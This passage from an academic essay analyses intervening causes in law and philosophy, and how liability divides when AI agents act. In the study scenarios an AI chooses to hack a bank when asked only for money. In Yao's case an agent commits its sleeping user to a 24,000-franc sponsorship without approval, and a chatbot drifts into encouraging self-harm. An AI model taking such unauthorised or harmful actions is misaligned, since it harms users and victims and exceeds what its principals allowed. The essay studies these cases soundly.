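| AI | human | hacker | 27.4 | 92.7 |

When the instructor chose the crime, people rated the human higher than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is because a human can refuse an instruction, while people see an AI that follows one as having little freedom to do otherwise. On this view, an obedient AI resembles a mechanism that passes on the instructor's influence. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control or autonomy people thought the AI had.

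In the table, an AI that chooses criminal means itself, instead of being instructed to use them, reduces the instructor's rating about as much as a person does. The human instructor's rating falls by about 31 points when an AI makes that choice, and the AI instructor's rating falls by about 29 when a human does. AI instructors start from a lower rating, however.

These falls don't isolate the effect of freedom. When the choice of crime moves from the user to the AI, the user no longer does anything wrong, and the AI's wrongdoing becomes its own decision. The user is also less able to foresee the hack, and his average foreseeability rating drops from 81.0 to 42.4. The results are compatible with the legal rule, with the grading of causes by normality, and with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. Separating these accounts would require, for example, a case in which the user knows that the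 AI is likely to choose a crime.

In the fifth study, splitting the AI into parts also lowered the user's causal rating. The 160 participants read that a language model had planned the hack and a separate software tool had carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, his rating was 25.0, about half his rating when the AI was a single system. Participants rated the tool at 78.4 and the language model at 68.7. The user's request was equally innocent in both versions, so the drop probably reflects the longer chain, or a tendency to spread causality over more parties. When the user had ordered the crime, splitting the AI made little difference, and his rating was 88.7.

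In the fourth study, 160 participants read about the company that developed the AI as well as the user. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user then ordered the hack. Like Anne, the company wrongfully supplied something dangerous, and a later person deliberately used it to do harm. Hart and Honoré's rule would excuse the company, unless people were already known to exploit such systems.

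Participants gave the developer an average causal rating of 77.9, not significantly different from the malicious user's, and thought the developer was best able to foresee the outcome. These judgments agree with Halpern and Hitchcock's result that Anne remains a cause, and with Feinberg's view of expectable acts.

The developer knew of the danger, whereas Anne was only negligent. In the study's other version, the company had simply failed to run the tests, the user had asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. The developer's causal rating did not differ significantly between the two versions. Including the developer lowered people's ratings of the user, especially in the version where the AI chose to hack, but hardly affected those of the AI.

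## Explicit markers for agents, and whether the break belongs to causation

In the experiments, a later wrongful choice lowered the earlier agent's rating, but not to zero. A modeller who wants to exclude Anne entirely when Bob is malicious can write Hart and Honoré's rule into the model, which must then record which variables are decisions and which decisions were voluntary. Computer scientists have models that mark decisions, but voluntariness needs further variables for threats, beliefs and motives. These additions do not change what would have happened without Anne's spill, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a rule concerns causation at all.

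### Models that mark decisions

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with separate kinds of node for chance events, decisions and the decision-maker's utility. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts it with a plain causal graph, which draws all three alike. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, extend influence diagrams to several agents. In their causal games, a decision variable has no probability distribution until its agent adopts a decision rule, which specifies what to do given each thing the agent might observe. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) assigns each decision and utility variable to a particular agent, who chooses decision rules to maximise expected utility.

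We can model the tip-off as a small causal game. The informant decides whether to talk (T), and the hostile man, who hears what she says, decides whether to set out and attack (K). Suppose that setting out lowers his utility by 1, harming the victim raises it by 5, and he can't find the victim without the address. Staying at home gives him 0, while setting out gives him 5 − 1 = 4 if she talks and −1 if she is silent. His best rule is therefore to attack if and only if she talks, which is the earlier equation K = T. Once both agents have chosen their rules, the game is an ordinary structural causal model and the tip is a but-for cause of the harm.

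Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, go in the other direction, from a structural causal model to a game. Some of the model's variables belong to agents, and each move in the game is an intervention on one of those variables. They still use the Halpern–Pearl definition to work out what a move causes, so marking which variables belong to agents doesn't change the verdict on the informant.

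Causal games do add a choice about when to intervene on the first act. The intervention can come after the agents have settled on their rules, or before, when they know about it and can adapt. Suppose the hostile man could have found the address in a directory in advance, but didn't bother because he expected the informant's call. If we silence her after he has made his plans, he waits in vain and the victim is safe. If we silence her beforehand and he knows it, he uses the directory and attacks anyway. The tip is therefore a but-for cause only under the later intervention. Under the earlier one, the informant is excused because the man can plan ahead, which he could do just as well if a gang were forcing him to attack.

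### A test for agents

In all these models, someone has to specify which variables are decisions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its behaviour on learning that its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

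0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now swap the two probabilities for the cheese and let the mouse learn of the change. Left becomes the better choice, so the mouse switches.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a "mechanism" variable that specifies how it depends on the others. The mouse's choice counts as a decision because its mechanism responds to the mechanism for the cheese, and would stop responding if the choice had no effect on anything. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would work the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

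Applied to the people in our stories, the test finds agents nearly everywhere:

| Intermediary | Would he or she act differently on learning that the act had different effects? | Is the act free, deliberate and informed? |
|---|---|---|
| malicious Bob | yes, he would not bother if the gasoline could not burn | yes |
| careless Bob | yes, he would keep his cigarette if he knew it would start a fire | no |
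| man whom a gang threatens with death | yes, he would refuse if attacking did not save his life | no |
| nurse who unknowingly injects poison | yes, she would put the syringe down | no |
| sleepwalker | no | no |

The threatened man is a clear example of an agent, since he attacks only because of what will happen if he doesn't. The test separates people who act for reasons from people who merely move, which resembles one narrow sense of "voluntary" in law. That sense excludes movements made by reflex, in sleep or under hypnosis. The legal philosopher Michael Moore lists it as a condition on intervening actors in the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law. He lists freedom from coercion separately, along with being a responsible agent, which the mouse is not.

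### The rule and its exceptions

A simple version of the rule says that no earlier act causes what a later voluntary act produces. In the language of the models:

An earlier act X = x is not a cause of the harm if a later voluntary act D = d is an actual cause of it.

The first option is to count every marked decision as voluntary. The informant is then no longer a cause, and neither is Anne. Blocking the edge into Bob's decision left her harm at 1, but this rule excludes the earlier act as a cause whatever route its influence takes. However, careless Bob's throw is also a decision, so the rule excludes Anne even in the case where Hart and Honoré would count her as a cause.

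Duress is the clearest exception. Let G be 1 if a gang leader threatens to kill a man unless he attacks, K be 1 if the man attacks, and H be 1 if the victim is harmed, with K = G and H = K. The attack is a marked decision, so under the simple rule the gang leader did not cause the harm. To avoid this result, the model needs a variable C for duress, and the attack should count as voluntary only if C = 0. C has to be set to its actual value, because without the threat the man is free and does not attack.

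C should be 1 only for some threats. A threat of death should count, but a threat to stop lending the man money should not, so the modeller needs a threshold for how bad the consequences of refusing would have been. The man might also have wanted to attack anyway. Simester thinks a threat can cause another person's act when fear of the threat dominated that person's motivation. Suppose K = max(G, M), where M is 1 if the man has his own reasons to attack. When M is 1, the threat makes no difference to whether he attacks, so C should be 0. For a sufficiently serious threat, C = min(G, 1 − M) gives this result.

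Suppose a visitor secretly fills a syringe with poison, and a nurse who thinks it holds medicine injects a patient. Her injection is a decision, so the simple rule clears the visitor. In Kennedy (No 2), the House of Lords named deception and mistake among the exceptions, together with duress, necessity, youth and vulnerability. A causal game captures part of this through its information arrows. If Bob doesn't notice the gasoline, no arrow runs from the spill to his throw. But if the nurse has read a label that the visitor forged, she has false information. To handle deception, the model therefore needs a different variable, J, which is 1 only if the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts are true.

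The difficult part is choosing which facts J should cover. Suppose someone gives the hostile man the right address but lies that the victim insulted his sister. The man knows whom he is attacking and how the attack will harm the victim, but he would have stayed at home if he had known the truth. If J covers only facts about the harm, he counts as informed and the liar is not a cause. If J covers everything that would have changed his mind, the liar remains a cause, but anyone who had exaggerated the victim's faults might be one too.

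In the remaining test case, the first person intends the intermediary's act. She pays a man to attack someone, and he does so freely and with full knowledge, so C = 0 and J = 1, and the rule clears her. One repair is to add a variable R, which is 1 if the first person supplied the motive. This follows the condition in Moore's list that the later actor must act independently of any motive the defendant supplied. Another repair is to consider the first person's aim, which a modeller could work out from her utilities in a causal game. This follows a common-law maxim, also on Moore's list, that no harm is too remote if intended.

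The two repairs give different results for an informant who hates the victim and gives the victim's address to a man who is already hostile. She intends the attack but supplies no motive for it, so she is a cause only if the test is intention. Simester would make neither repair. He thinks criminal law should keep the rule and deal with people who assist or encourage a crime under its separate rules on complicity. The person who paid for the attack would then be guilty as an accomplice, without having caused the injury.

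| First person | Intermediary | Cause under the simple rule? | What the exception needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gang leader | acts under threat of death | no | C: whether a serious enough threat moved him |
| visitor with the poison | deceived nurse | no | J: whether her relevant beliefs were true |
| person who pays for an attack | acts freely for the money | no | R: who supplied the motive, or a variable for the first person's aim |

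With C, J, R and a condition that the second agent meant to exploit the situation, the rule gives the results Hart and Honoré wanted for malicious Bob, careless Bob, the threatened man and the bribed one. It still gives the wrong result in an English case from 1975, Regina v. Blaue. A man stabbed a woman who, as a Jehovah's Witness, refused a blood transfusion although she knew she would die without it. Her refusal was free and informed, but the court upheld his conviction for manslaughter. Simester explains that the wound was still bleeding when she died, and that a mere failure to interrupt a physical process cannot break the causal chain. One could restrict the rule to positive acts, or suspend it while the first injury is still at work. The second restriction is a problem in Anne's case, though, because her gasoline is what burns and so is still at work too.

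### Mill, Lewis and Hall against selection

Adding C, J and R does not change any counterfactual about the fire or the attack. The rule also relies on an ordinary test of causation, since we must establish that Bob's act caused the fire before we can stop calling Anne's act a cause. This suggests that the rule selects among causes already identified in the model.

Halpern and Hitchcock quote three philosophers who would say so. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis said he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out some causes. Ned Hall contrasted this habit with an "egalitarian" sense of "cause", in which a full list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry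 wood. On such views, Anne's spill caused the fire whatever Bob was like, and a court that leaves it out is doing something other than describing causes.

Halpern and Hitchcock agree with their opponents that the egalitarian notion is right for the equations, which describe objective dependence, and that practical concerns guide people when they pick out a cause. They differ only in tying actual causation to those practical concerns rather than to objective dependence. They see it as a specialised notion for attributing an outcome after the event, especially in law and morality. They cite Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe's argument that people use it to find suitable targets for corrective action, and Tania Lombrozo's that it identifies dependence that carries over to other situations. A notion that counted oxygen as a cause of every fire would serve neither purpose.

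That is a good argument for selecting among causes, but not for Hart and Honoré's rule in particular. If arsonists are hard to deter and gasoline is easy to store safely, Anne is the best target for corrective action after a deliberate fire. Fires also depend on spilled gasoline whether the smoker is careless or malicious. A person who selected causes for these purposes would often still select Anne.

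Whether the break belongs to causation matters because other definitions build on actual causation. If it does, then when Bob is malicious, Anne's degree of responsibility is 0, and so is her degree of blame if she knew he would be malicious. She has also harmed nobody under the definition of harm based on a default utility. If the break comes later, she can still be a cause and a source of harm even if a court decides, for its own reasons, not to convict her. Only the second arrangement fits easily with the different results in criminal law and tort law when a man leaves his victim unconscious and a gang member then shoots the victim. Halpern and Hitchcock could assign each branch of law its own normality ordering, but it seems simpler to say that the facts about causation are the same and that punishment and compensation have different conditions.

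### Moore's objections

Moore attacks the legal doctrine in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), which Simester discusses at length. Lawyers often treat a free choice as if it had no causes. Moore replies that people choose for reasons, and that reasons are causes. He concludes that a choice has earlier causes like any other event, so it cannot break the causal chain. The equation K = min(T, M) represents the same idea, since the man's attack depends on both the tip and his hostility.

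Moore also objects to letting anyone's intentions settle what caused what. Under the traditional doctrine, a freak natural event normally relieves the first wrongdoer of responsibility, but not if he planned on it. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case like this, in which one person knocks another down under a tree that then falls and kills him. She argued that whether the blow caused the death depends on what the world is like, not on what the attacker believed or wanted. Moore agrees. He thinks intervening-cause rules can at most be rules about who should answer for a harm, and he would replace them with separate grounds of liability, such as creating an opportunity for someone else to do harm.

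Simester concedes that choices have causes but thinks Moore should have asked whether the *first agent* caused the second agent's choice. He compares a free person to a turbulent stream. Someone who drops a ping-pong ball into it affects where the ball is a moment later, but so many other forces act on the ball that its eventual course is not up to the person who dropped it. Likewise, an opportunity is one small influence among the many that shape a free decision.

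The comparison suits some cases better than others. The tip raised the probability of attack from 0.01 to 0.30, and for a man who attacks if and only if told, it determines the outcome. Simester admits that free agents are sometimes predictable and that the rule applies even when they are. He therefore bases the rule on a moral principle, that nobody should have the power to deliberately make another person guilty of a crime. This explains why the rule matters more in criminal law than in tort, where a judgment does not make the defendant a criminal. Simester, one of the rule's leading defenders, thus agrees with Moore that its basis is not metaphysical.

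### Factual cause first, legal cause second

Courts already keep the two questions apart by looking first for a cause in fact and then for a proximate cause. Honoré's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the second stage as a set of grounds for limiting responsibility. Some rules courts have applied at that stage plainly have nothing to do with how the world works. At common law, a death counted as homicide only if it came within a year and a day of the injury. For a time, a railroad whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the houses the sparks themselves ignited, a rule courts defended as protecting a young industry.

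The more principled tests at this stage do not produce Hart and Honoré's rule about free and deliberate acts either, so it is a separate rule. Under the harm-within-the-risk test, the harm must be of the kind that made the act wrongful. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because it might explode, so a person who drops one is not the legal cause of a death that occurs because the can cut someone's toe. Spilling gasoline is negligent because it might catch fire, and it did, so Anne is a legal cause with either Bob. A foreseeability test would clear her only if Bob's act was hard to foresee.

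Calling all this "causation" invites two objections. Simester quotes D.M. Clarke's worry that if causation already depends on liability, holding people liable because they caused an injury is a mere tautology. Moore objects that if criminal law exists to punish people in proportion to the harm they culpably cause, a judge's balance of social interests is no substitute for a finding about what they caused. Both objections are weaker if a model keeps the stages separate, as Halpern does with cause, responsibility and blame. He thinks formal models have the advantage of moving legal disputes to the question of which model better describes the world. With C, J and R written out, the lawyers for Anne and for the gang leader would have to argue about what the second agent knew, feared and wanted, while agreeing that the first act was a but-for cause.

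### Allocating liability for AI agents

A current proposal for AI agents focuses on this later stage. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) considers systems that plan and carry out long tasks for a user, and asks how courts should divide liability when such a system does something the user never chose and the developer never specifically foresaw. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

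His request was a but-for cause of the commitment, and so was the developer's release of the system. Yao does not look for a point at which the system's choice broke the chain. Courts should instead use the log of the interaction to answer four questions about the harmful step:

- Had a human set an overall goal?
- Did a series of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the system's declared scope and permissions?
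- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as a large payment, without confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the user's goal, but he had not approved it. Yao compares the system to an independent contractor, whose client sets the result but does not control the methods and is generally not liable for them. Liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer if the system had no spending limits and could agree to payments without asking for approval. The user would share that liability if he had knowingly given the system blanket authority to pay.

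If the system abandons the user's goal altogether, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, Yao would release the user from all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares the system to an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, for which the employer is not liable.

None of the four questions is about whether the system acted freely. A single break in the causal chain also could not give Yao's results, because the user and the developer both act before the system does. A break at the system's decision would release them both and leave the victim with nobody to sue. Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a defence by itself. The frolic analogy also leaves the victim without a defendant, because an employee on a frolic is personally liable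 for the harm he does, but an AI system has nothing to pay with. Yao therefore has to turn to product liability to find one.
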